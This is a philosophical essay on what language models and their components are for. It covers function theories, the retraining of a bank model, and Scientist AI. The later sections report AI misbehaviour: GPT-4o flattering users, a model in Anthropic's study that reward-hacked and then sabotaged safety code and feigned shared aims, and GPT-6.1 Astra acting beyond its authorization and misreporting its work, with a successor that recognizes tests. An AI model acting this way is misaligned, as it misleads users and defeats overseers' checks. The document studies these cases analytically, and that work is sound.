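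This conflicts with the strict rule about development, since a prompt develops nothing that lasts. Neander could accept it as easily as she accepts the shoe that serves as a hammer. But it is doubtful that learning explains why a wrong number for "cyan" is a mistake. It is a mistake because the user asked for the numbers that specify cyan, and it would be one even if the model learned nothing from the examples.

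Coelho Mollo and Millière's more speculative case is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The records did not describe the board or the rules, but there is evidence that the model came to represent the state of the board internally and used this to predict legal moves. They suggest that its proximate function of predicting the next token gave rise to another, predicting moves that the rules allow. This fits the etiological theory well, at least for the parts of the model that track the board. Those parts exist because tracking the board reduced prediction error, even if the researchers did not have that in mind.

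### Grindrod's reservations

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either stage gives a model functions that concern the world. For pre-training, he imagines a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. A model trained on enough text in this language would presumably learn to predict it well and could write more of it. If pre-training works just as well on text that refers to nothing, it is hard to see how it could give a model the function of describing the world.

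What real texts say depends partly on the world. Most pages say "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, and the model predicts "Canberra" because most pages say so. But when the text conflicts with the world, as on the mistaken page, pre-training rewards the model for predicting the text. This supports Grindrod, at least about the model as a whole and ordinary text. Othello-GPT is a harder case for him, because a record of legal moves can't conflict with the rules.

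He has a different objection about fine-tuning. He calls fine-tuning "relatively marginal" compared with pre-training, which usually takes far more computing power, time and money, and he thinks it would be odd if such a small step made the difference between meaningful and meaningless output. Fine-tuning also isn't why these models are impressive, since GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks with pre-training alone.

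This is a good point about where a model's abilities come from, but its function can come from elsewhere. A locksmith can cut a key in a minute from a blank that took a factory much longer to make. Most of what lets the key turn a lock, such as its strength and general shape, comes from the factory, yet the cutting determines which lock it is for. Fine-tuning could similarly be a small part of the work and still determine what the assistant is for. Grindrod's word "marginal" also fits less well now that companies commonly follow the first fine-tuning with long reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

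Grindrod thinks the output is still meaningful, and that we should explain its meaning by the language it belongs to, since words already have meanings before any particular speaker uses them. If he is right, a model's sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can be true whether or not the model is for telling the truth. The meaning of the output is then a separate issue from the function of the model.

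### Three places to look for a purpose

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* says that a language model has a proper function, in Millikan's term, because its designers intended it to produce true sentences relevant to the user's question. It compares the model with a thermostat that displays a temperature of 70.3 degrees. The thermostat has no intentions, but people designed it to show the temperature, so what it displays is true or false. By contrast, if an exact copy of a language model came about by cosmic accident, nothing it produced would be true or false. The essay's account of how the model works relies partly on what ChatGPT replied when asked, which is poor evidence, but the claim about design doesn't depend on those details.

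"True sentences" is too narrow. The same assistant also writes bedtime stories, and describing a dragon in one is not a malfunction. It is also unclear which designers count. The researchers who pre-trained the model may have wanted the best possible predictor, while the people who turned it into a product wanted something customers would pay for. Anyone who says that a model is a tool because its builders made it to be one has to say which builders, and at which stage. A thermostat doesn't raise this difficulty, since everyone who builds one means it to show the temperature.

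Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more cautious. They list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose without choosing between them:

- the intentions of the designers, who have a role for the system in mind
- whatever promotes the system's own survival, or the nearest equivalent of survival for an AI system
- the goals of the people and the system together, considered as one larger system

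They illustrate the second with wasps that people trained to detect explosives by putting sugar in TNT. The wasps learned to fly to things that smell of TNT and try to extract sugar from them. To the trainers, the flight is for finding explosives, but in terms of the wasp's survival, it is for finding food. An assistant's equivalent of survival might be staying in service, in which case its answers are for whatever makes the company keep it and build on it. On the third option, the customer and the assistant are trying together to find out the capital of Australia, and the answer "Canberra" gets its purpose from that joint project.

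Cappelen and Dever propose that we adopt the kind of purpose that would give us, as interpreters of the system, the most knowledge. They admit that it is far from obvious which kind this is, and the principle may pick out more than one. A traveler who wants to know the capital will learn most by treating the answer as an attempt at a true statement, as the designers intended. A researcher who wonders why all of a company's assistants end their answers with a question may learn more by asking what has kept earlier versions in service.

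### What the parts are for

Some researchers ask what a model's parts are for, as well as what the whole model is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that researchers in this field try to describe the functions of a network's components in two ways. They may take the network apart and try to work out what each component does, or they may start with a concept the network might use, such as a capital city, and look for components that correspond to it.

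The second method can find a correspondence without finding a function. Grindrod describes probing, in which researchers train a small separate classifier to read a property from a model's internal states. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but the model may not use it. Similarly, you may be able to tell from a toaster's warmth that it is on, though that is not what the toaster is for. To establish even a system function in Cummins's sense, researchers have to change the component and see whether the model's output changes, as Thompson did with the cells of his circuit.

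Nobody at the company planned any of these components. According to a later critic's summary, Hurshman argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that the components of opaque neural networks therefore have no functions that derive from intentions. Such functions would require engineers to have beliefs about how the components work, which they lack. A zipper's designer, by contrast, knows what each tooth does.

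The critic's reply is *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference. Its central notion is the deployment function, which it defines first for systems and then for their parts:

- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to what the system is for by doing F.

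The second definition doesn't require anyone to know about the component. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which resists seawater unusually well because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that are hard to fracture. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea. According to the paper, the minerals had the function of forming the plates because that is how they helped the concrete last. In the same way, a component that helps our assistant recall capitals has that function because people use the assistant to answer questions, however the component came to be there.

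This gives each part a more specific function than Thompson's general intention gave his cells. People's intentions determine what the whole is for, and how a component contributes determines its particular function. The disagreement with Hurshman may also be smaller than it looks. If a function derives from an intention only when somebody intends that very component to do something, the minerals have no such function. The paper doesn't claim otherwise, since it holds that an intention about the whole is enough to give a part its function.

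The account has more trouble with malfunction, which is supposed to be its advantage over Cummins's. The paper says that components malfunction when they don't make their "characteristic contribution", because the system is really supposed to do something. But by the definition, a component that contributes nothing has no function, so it can't fail. One could define a component's characteristic contribution as the one it makes when the system succeeds. That works for a component that usually helps to recall capitals and goes wrong on one question, but not for one that further training has permanently damaged, unless we compare it with its earlier state. That comparison relies on the model's history, but the paper says that deployment functions don't depend on how the system was trained. Roman builders could compare a bad block of concrete with many others, but the company may have only one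 model of this type.

The paper's first definition also counts any use as a deployment function. If somebody uses the assistant to write fake restaurant reviews, writing them is one of its deployment functions, and a component that makes the reviews sound sincere has the function of doing that. Grzankowski and colleagues' rule is probably too strict about new uses, but this definition is too lenient. It could borrow the ICE theory's requirement that a function have a justified plan that people pass on, although a well-organized fake-review business would still meet that requirement.

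The paper's strongest argument is that researchers study components to predict failures and build models that serve us better, so they care about what a component does for us now, not about the role that training once stabilized. This is persuasive for repairs, but less so for predicting failures, where it also helps to know what the score rewarded, as with Layzell's receivers. For example, a component that training favored because it matched the wording of exam questions may help an assistant answer customers until they phrase their questions differently. Knowing why training favored the component can help us predict when it will stop being useful.

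### When a retrained model is a different artifact

Play-Doh's manufacturer changed the product over the years but kept the name, and companies likewise retrain a model and keep selling it under the same name. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a program on thousands of past loans to predict which applicants will default. The program gets good at this, but some of its mistakes cost more than others, so the bank retrains it to minimize the money lost instead of the number of errors. Cappelen and Dever point out that the program may now make more mistakes about who will default.

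Suppose that wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank $1,000 in interest and that wrongly granting one costs it $10,000.

| | Good applicants refused | Bad loans granted | Total mistakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 20 | 20 | 40 | $220,000 |
| After retraining | 50 | 10 | 60 | $150,000 |

Retraining has made the program worse at predicting defaults but better at saving money, so whether the program has improved depends on which of these it is now for. An applicant marked "likely to default" may want to know which it is, because after retraining the mark means something closer to "not worth the risk to the bank".

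This could be one program with a new function or a new program that has replaced the old one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* requires two programs of the same kind to have the same function as well as the same workings and parts. By that standard, it is now a different kind of program because its function has changed, even though it has the same layers and connections and still calculates a number from an application. By the same test, an assistant is a different kind of thing from the pre-trained model it came from, but a routine update that only corrects some facts does not change its kind.

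Applying this test requires a theory of function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that rival theories lead to different views of what kinds of artifact exist. They also imply different dates for when our imaginary company's assistant began to exist. If the company meant to sell an assistant from the start, an intentional theorist can say that the model was an unfinished assistant throughout pre-training. An etiological theorist will probably date the assistant from fine-tuning, when training first favored good answers. On a use-based theory, the model may become an assistant when somebody works out how to get answers from it and tells other people, which could be before fine-tuning or long after.

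Whether a fine-tuned model is the same kind of thing as the pre-trained model is also a separate question from whether it is the same model. When a company fine-tunes a model, it normally keeps a copy of the pre-trained weights, and it may make both a legal assistant and a tutor from them. These are two different models, so they can't both be identical to the pre-trained one, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other. It seems more accurate to say that both descend from it, as two breeds of dog can descend from one. Play-Doh didn't raise this question in the same way, because each tub was a separate object and only the type persisted.

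Knowing that a new model descends from an old one doesn't settle how much it has inherited. The etiological theory can allow a component of the tutor to keep a function it got in pre-training, as long as later training preserved the component because it had the same effect. If later training merely left the component alone, its function may be out of date, like that of the Basset hound's ears. A company has to test the new model to find out which parts of the old behavior remain. If the bank had checked the first version of its loan program for bias against certain neighborhoods, it would have to check the second version too, even if everyone agreed that it was the same program.

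## Flattery and reward hacking: when training selects what builders rejected

Retraining gave the bank the change it wanted in its loan program, but it can also give a model a habit that the company training it has forbidden in writing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

### The rule and the reward

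OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The version of April 11, two weeks before the update, has a rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". It says the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The user's opinions shouldn't change the facts in an answer. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should be a sounding board "rather than a sponge that doles out praise".

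In one of the document's examples, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. A good answer can praise the odd, specific details, but should also mention that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 pattern. An answer that only praises the poem breaks the rule.

Users can override the rule against flattery because it belongs to the "user" level of OpenAI's hierarchy of instructions. The neighboring rule about honesty is at the same level, and the document says users can override it explicitly but not implicitly. If the flattery rule works the same way, users can get nothing but praise by asking for it, but merely enjoying praise doesn't count as asking.

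OpenAI had published its view on flattery, with examples, so its intention was clear. By contrast, the researchers who trained a mouse to find a yellow line may have had no view about yellow gems.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals the company uses when it updates such a model. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. OpenAI's engineers also decide how much each signal counts. The rule against flattery therefore competed with the company's other goals.

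The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the thumbs signal is a likely contributor but not the proven cause.

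A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can reply frankly or with flattery. The main signal gives the frank reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total that comes from users' thumbs, then

total score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × thumbs signal

| Share from thumbs (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
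|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. The main signal favors the frank reply at every value of w, but once w exceeds 0.375, training makes the flattering reply more likely. An engineer who raises w from 0.2 to 0.5 may only mean to listen more to users.

### Why the tests missed it

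Before the launch, the model's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations that could have held up the launch measured flattery. The company had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time but had not made it an explicit part of hands-on testing. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, while the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease and later described this as "the wrong call".

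The trial with users was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on these measures, so the trial was likely to miss the problem that the new reward signal had helped to create. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, because they knew the Model Spec well and were judging whether the answers matched it.

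The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday night the company changed the model's hidden instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would give more to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people tire of, but an adviser who always agrees can keep a person satisfied for months. The remedies in the second account are more promising. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, listen more to its hands-on testers, and let behavior problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. Neither account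 proposed a better rule against flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own", and said that strong evaluations must back them up.

### Whether the flattery was a malfunction

On an intentional theory, the flattery was a malfunction because OpenAI meant the model to be frank. The company's first account describes users' feedback as a way of teaching models to apply the principles in the Model Spec. If that is right, the feedback was a means to that end, and a conflict between the feedback and the principles counts against the feedback. This would answer the objection that OpenAI also meant the model to please its users and added the thumbs signal for that purpose.

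An etiological theorist has to look at what training favored. Flattering replies became more common because similar replies had scored well, partly by winning users' approval. If learning from feedback can create functions, as Nicholas Shea holds, then flattery has the function of winning approval. It performed that function well, and by this standard it failed when a user who wanted praise got a frank reply.

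These conclusions are compatible, since one is about the product and the other is about a habit it acquired in training. Breeders favored flat faces in bulldogs because buyers liked them. The faces appeal to buyers, as they were selected to do, but they also make it hard for many of the dogs to breathe.

Selection also took place among whole versions of the model, when OpenAI discarded the flattering version and kept its predecessor. An etiological theorist can therefore say that training selected flattery within one version and that the company then selected against that version, so she doesn't have to say that ChatGPT is for flattering people.

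Use-based theories explain the fault in terms of what users were trying to do. OpenAI noticed that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Their use plan was roughly to describe a problem, get an honest opinion, and then decide. A flattering answer spoils this plan even if the user enjoys reading it. The thumbs buttons recorded whether users liked the answer, but many users would not have known until much later whether the advice was good.

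The rule would have led you to expect frank answers, but knowing about the new reward signal would have given you a reason to test for flattery, even if you could not have been sure of finding it.

### Learning to cheat

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the flattery as an example of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the intended task. The label fits only loosely. The users who clicked thumbs-up presumably did like the answers, so the signal recorded what it was supposed to. The mistake was to assume that answers people liked were also helpful. A clearer case is a model that is asked to repair a program and makes the automatic tests report success without repairing anything.

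In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in this way.

1. They took a pre-trained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real production training, choosing tasks on which they knew cheating could earn a high score.
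3. They tested it for other kinds of misconduct, which this training had not rewarded.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same point in training its results on the other tests became much worse. It cooperated with fictional criminals, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When they had it work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of attempts. Standard safety training on chat conversations made its behavior in chats acceptable, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

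Training rewarded the cheating, so an etiological theorist can say that the cheating was for getting a high score. Unlike the flattery and the cheating, the sabotage was not rewarded, so on her theory it has no function and is a by-product, like the thumping noise of the heart. The history of selection was a better guide to how Layzell's radio receivers behaved than his intentions were. But here even researchers who knew everything the score rewarded could not have predicted the sabotage from that alone.

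We can't infer from the study how often this happens, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that made cheating easy. But the study shows that it can happen in the kind of training a company uses.

### Permission to cheat

Preventing the cheating also prevented the other misconduct, and so did more varied safety training. A third, more surprising remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to add a line to the training prompt saying, in effect, that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

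Permitting a model to cheat during training does not make it worse in every way. Anthropic's explanation is that a pre-trained model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens a broader pattern of bad behavior. Cheating that the prompt permits does not belong to that pattern. Similarly, if a bank hires someone to try to break into its vault, nobody who knows about the arrangement will conclude from the attempt that she is a thief.

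Two papers from the previous month have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, and they support the general idea with different experiments. The one subtitled "Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment", which is *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), includes a rough mathematical model that doesn't mention character at all. Its starting point is that training changes a model only as far as the model's behavior differs from what the score rewards. A simplified version is

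increase in ordinary use = k × (rewarded level − level that the instruction already produces)

Here k measures how far a change made with the instruction in the prompt carries over to prompts without it. If k is 1, the change carries over completely.

If a model cheats on 10 percent of tasks and the training score rewards cheating on 90 percent, ordinary training raises the rate by 80 points. If the model already cheats on 80 percent of tasks when the prompt tells it to, training with that prompt needs to add only 10 points. If half of that increase carries over to ordinary use (k = 0.5), the rate there rises from 10 to 15 percent. The increase is small because the instruction already produces most of the cheating that the score rewards, and customers use the model without that instruction.

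By the same reasoning, an instruction that also brought out the skills the engineers wanted to teach would reduce how much training strengthened those skills. And the more unusual the instruction makes the training prompts, the less of the useful learning may carry over, which is why the paper's experimenters kept their instructions simple. This account describes a single trait and doesn't explain by itself why cheating should lead to sabotage. It and Anthropic's explanation can both be partly right, since one is about how much training has to change and the other is about which habits change together.

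### What the permission does not remove

The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), reports an important limit. The researchers trained models to write insecure code, using a prompt that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant". Afterward the models rarely misbehaved on unrelated questions when they had no special prompt, or one that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. But they misbehaved readily when the prompt said "You are evil", and to some degree when it said "You write insecure code" or even "You write secure code".

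The last result is the oddest, because someone who writes "You write secure code" wants good code. The sentence probably had this effect because it resembles the training situation, in which the models wrote code under a prompt about what they were. If so, its resemblance to earlier prompts affected the models more than what it asked for. A company that relies on inoculation should therefore test a model with prompts that resemble the ones from training, including harmless ones.

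Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. It did so 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. Like the permission in Anthropic's study, the new framing changed the apparent purpose of the trained behavior but not the behavior itself.

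Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the same difference in the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first measuring the direction of the first training step. That step moved the model more strongly toward bad answers on unrelated questions with the insecure framing than with the educational one. This held for 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two framings shared.

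After 375 steps, Nadaf had a judge model rate 400 answers from each trained model. Models trained on code with the insecure framing gave bad answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for models trained with the educational framing. If anything, the educational framing, which should have protected the models, led to more bad answers.

Nadaf used a different model and a different kind of training, and studied insecure code instead of cheating, so this isn't a failed replication of Anthropic's result. The effect was also weak in every version, so a real difference would have been hard to see. But the result shows that a benign framing can't be counted on to protect a model, at least not a small one.

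Nadaf also found evidence that something like a reckless character exists in the model before the harmful training. Across four unrelated subjects, the same pattern in the model's internal activity distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced bad answers from 27.7 percent to none, which supports the idea that narrow training draws on a general character. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so it isn't a remedy for anyone who still wants the model to learn from the training.

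### What a stated intention is to a model

The researchers at Anthropic did not want their customers' models to cheat, but they told the model in the prompt that cheating was fine. They meant this in a limited way, since they wanted to study cheating on those tasks. The training algorithm used only the text of the prompt, the model's output and the score, so the weights would have changed in the same way if the researchers had been joking.

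This is a problem for anyone who thinks that builders make a system safe by intending it to be safe. As with the CoinRun agent, an intention affects what the system does only if it leads someone to act, such as by choosing the data, weighting the reward or writing a sentence that the model will process. Once the sentence is part of the training, its effects have to be found by experiment. For example, permission to cheat reduced sabotage, and "You write secure code" brought out misconduct.

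The plain meaning of a prompt has some effect. A prompt about the weather would presumably not have worked as the permission did, and the permission to cheat went together with cheating. A stated intention can also have an effect without training. OpenAI reduced much of the harm from GPT-4o by changing the hidden instructions, before it replaced any weights. The model roughly followed the new instructions, but OpenAI could know this only by watching what the model did afterward.

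### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to follow GPT-6 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done and did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* also describes these findings as a comparison with the model's predecessor.

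OpenAI's purpose for the two models can't explain the difference between them. OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized scope better than the previous model, and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted less from GPT-6.1. Anyone who predicted GPT-6.1's behavior from this purpose would have been wrong.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the company's term for giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles may also favor getting past a lack of permission, but this is a guess about the cause. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still planned to investigate what had gone wrong.

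OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the earlier model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users. The new model still had problems with reporting. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found it similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. OpenAI's wish for honest reports didn't settle how much dishonesty was too much, so somebody had to set a limit and measure the model against it.

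Testing has a weakness here that it didn't have for zippers, because a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass a test it should fail. The same report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested. thezvi concludes that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground. The scores can't establish that, but they are weaker evidence of good behavior than they would be for a model that couldn't recognize tests.

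### Three jobs for an intention

A builder's intention can set the standard for what counts as a fault, as it did for Judson's fastener. OpenAI could call the flattery a failure even though its rule had not prevented it, and could say that GPT-6.1 Astra had overstepped its authority even though training had produced that behavior. Anthropic's researchers could call the model's successes cheating because the tasks were meant to test programming, even though the model scored very well and the prompt permitted cheating.

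An intention can also shape what training produces, though the cases differ. OpenAI's wish for frank answers had some influence, since the main reward signal had been limiting flattery, but that influence weakened when the weighting changed. In Anthropic's experiment, a sentence of permission had a large and useful effect that its wording didn't suggest. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how its wish for GPT-6.1 Astra to obey limits entered the model's training, and the company was still looking for the cause of the failure.

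Finally, an intention can give people a reason to intervene, but only together with evidence. OpenAI had the same rule against flattery when it finished the rollout on Friday and when it began to undo it on Monday. Over the weekend, it learned what the model was doing. With GPT-6.1 Astra, it knew about the problem before the release, so no customer had to discover it.

The evidence would not have been enough without the intention either. Users in the trial of GPT-4o had liked the flattering model. A company that wanted only its users' approval could have looked at the same conversations and kept the model in service.

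## Scientist AI: designing a system not to be an agent

OpenAI built GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out its users' tasks and tried to limit how it did so. Some researchers would rather build a system that pursues no goals, so that its behavior needs fewer limits.

### Tool AI in 2012

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which the post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

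Karnofsky thought that a much more powerful AI could work in the same way and would have no reason to trick anyone. Some readers took him to mean that a tool could propose improvements to its own program, though a person would have to make the changes. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and seems to have thought that Karnofsky was wrong about tools, but he conceded that the institute had not clearly answered the point in writing.

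Defenders of tool AI expected its design to keep a person between the calculation and the action, and to keep the calculation from favoring any outcome in the world. But a short program that acts on the tool's output removes the person. And the claim that a route planner favors no outcome is easier to believe when programmers wrote its scoring rule than when training produced it. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned in training to run to the wall, though nobody told it to.

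### The parts of Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more detailed design called Scientist AI. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that he launched LawZero to develop the system, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors.

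The system has two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories about causes and effects that could explain the data. It keeps many theories at once and weights each by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, with each extra bit of length halving the starting weight. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories.

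Suppose there are two theories about a new fever drug. If the drug works, a patient has a 0.9 chance of recovering by morning, and if it does nothing, the chance is 0.4. The theory that it does nothing is two bits shorter, so it starts with four times the weight. But the results of a trial are 20 times as probable if the drug works, so the theory that it works ends up with five times the weight of its rival. The system's answer is

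5/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.82

A system that adopted the better theory would have given a probability of 0.9. Averaging is meant to make the answers calibrated, so that about 82 percent of the answers the system assigns a probability of 0.82 turn out to be true. With more than a few theories nobody can do the calculation exactly, so the central component of the design is a neural network that learns to approximate it.

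A later LawZero paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), uses the name "Predictor" for the component that answers questions. It also describes how the Predictor should learn from text. A web page that names Sydney as the capital of Australia becomes a record that this page made this claim on this date. The record is true even though the page is wrong. Whether Sydney is the capital is a separate question, and the answer has to fit all the other records. A language model in pre-training would instead be trained to predict "Sydney" on that page. Similarly, the Predictor treats a diary whose author longs for power as evidence about the author, and isn't trained to continue it.

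### Why training should not reward influence

Bengio and colleagues hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals, and a range of possible actions. In designing Scientist AI, they keep the intelligence, limit the system's actions to giving probabilities, and try to exclude goals. They define a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else favors that outcome. By this definition, a classifier that simply fits its data has no goal, but one whose training counts errors about one class twice does. So our bank's loan program acquired a preference when the bank retrained it to save money. Butlin, who thinks agents must learn from consequences, would not count either version as an agent.

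Even a system whose only task is to predict can become more accurate by influencing what happens. Suppose a program forecasts a shop's sales every morning and is scored for accuracy every evening. When it forecasts low sales, the manager orders little stock, the shop sells out, and the forecast comes true. Training could therefore favor low forecasts, although nobody wanted the program to shrink the business.

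Bengio and colleagues propose several limits that would prevent this:

- Training adjusts the network to fit a fixed collection of records, and nothing that happens after an answer comes back as a score.
- Each question has a single correct probability, given the records and the starting weights, so the system can't choose among equally good answers for some other reason.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
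- A question can stipulate that nobody will see the answer or act on it.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues developed the first limit into a requirement they call consequence-invariant training, which also forbids developers to choose between trained versions by measuring their errors after release. If the shop's later sales are added to the data, they serve only as ordinary records for a future model. The Predictor can still learn to predict what its own forecasts would cause, because a question about their effects is like any other question.

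The limits are not enough when a forecast can make itself true. Suppose depositors are watching the forecast for a shaky bank. If the system announces a 5 percent chance of failure, few people withdraw their money and the chance stays at 5 percent. If it announces 90 percent, a bank run raises the chance to 90 percent. Either forecast would be accurate once people heard it, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Under the 2026 design, the program that surrounds the Predictor chooses by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. The system as a whole then has a preference, but one that its designers chose and can read.

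### Intention, constraint and evidence

A company that sells aspirin may intend that small children can't open the bottle. It can also fit a cap that has to be pushed down while turning, and test whether small children can open it. The intention defines what counts as a failure, the cap makes failure less likely, and the test measures how often the cap fails. The builders of an AI system can likewise offer an intention, a design and a test, and people who call a system a tool often don't say which of these they mean.

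LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a framework for AI "built to make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own". That description alone states an intention, but the design adds constraints, and there is some evidence.

| Part of the proposal | Type | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Honest predictions and no goals | Intention | Whether the trained system fits it |
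| No score from the effects of answers | Constraint on training | Whether goals can arise without such a score |
| No memory between questions | Constraint on architecture | Whether another program supplies the memory |
| Withholding answers that raise the risk of harm | Constraint on deployment | Whether the risk estimates are right |
| Turning ordinary text into records of who claimed what | Planned constraint | How to do it reliably |
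| Small networks that learn to weigh causal theories | Evidence about the method | Whether it works at a much larger scale |

A design constraint that exists only on paper is still an intention. The 2026 paper specifies what the conversion of text must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm for it. The 2025 paper reports that researchers had tried its preferred way of weighing theories only in particular domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems. The 2026 paper argues that the Predictor could keep the predictive power of a language model, but acknowledges that it doesn't test this.

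The 2026 paper also contains a proof, which doesn't fit neatly into the table. A proof can show that a constraint has a certain effect under certain assumptions, but it justifies trust in a particular system only as far as the evidence shows that the system meets those assumptions.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

AI safety researchers worry that a system like this could acquire a goal anyway. A Predictor with a hidden goal could answer honestly for years and give a false answer only when doing so would advance that goal.

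In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda is longer than the same theory without one. Ten extra bits divide its starting weight by 1,024, and the scheming would also use up computation that the network needs for prediction. They add that this threat needs more research. One reason for doubt is that any good theory of the world already has to describe people with hidden agendas, so reusing one of those descriptions may take few extra bits.

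The 2026 paper has a different reply, which concerns Predictors whose answers would raise the chance of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even after a guardrail has withheld the risky ones. It groups possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and proves that

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

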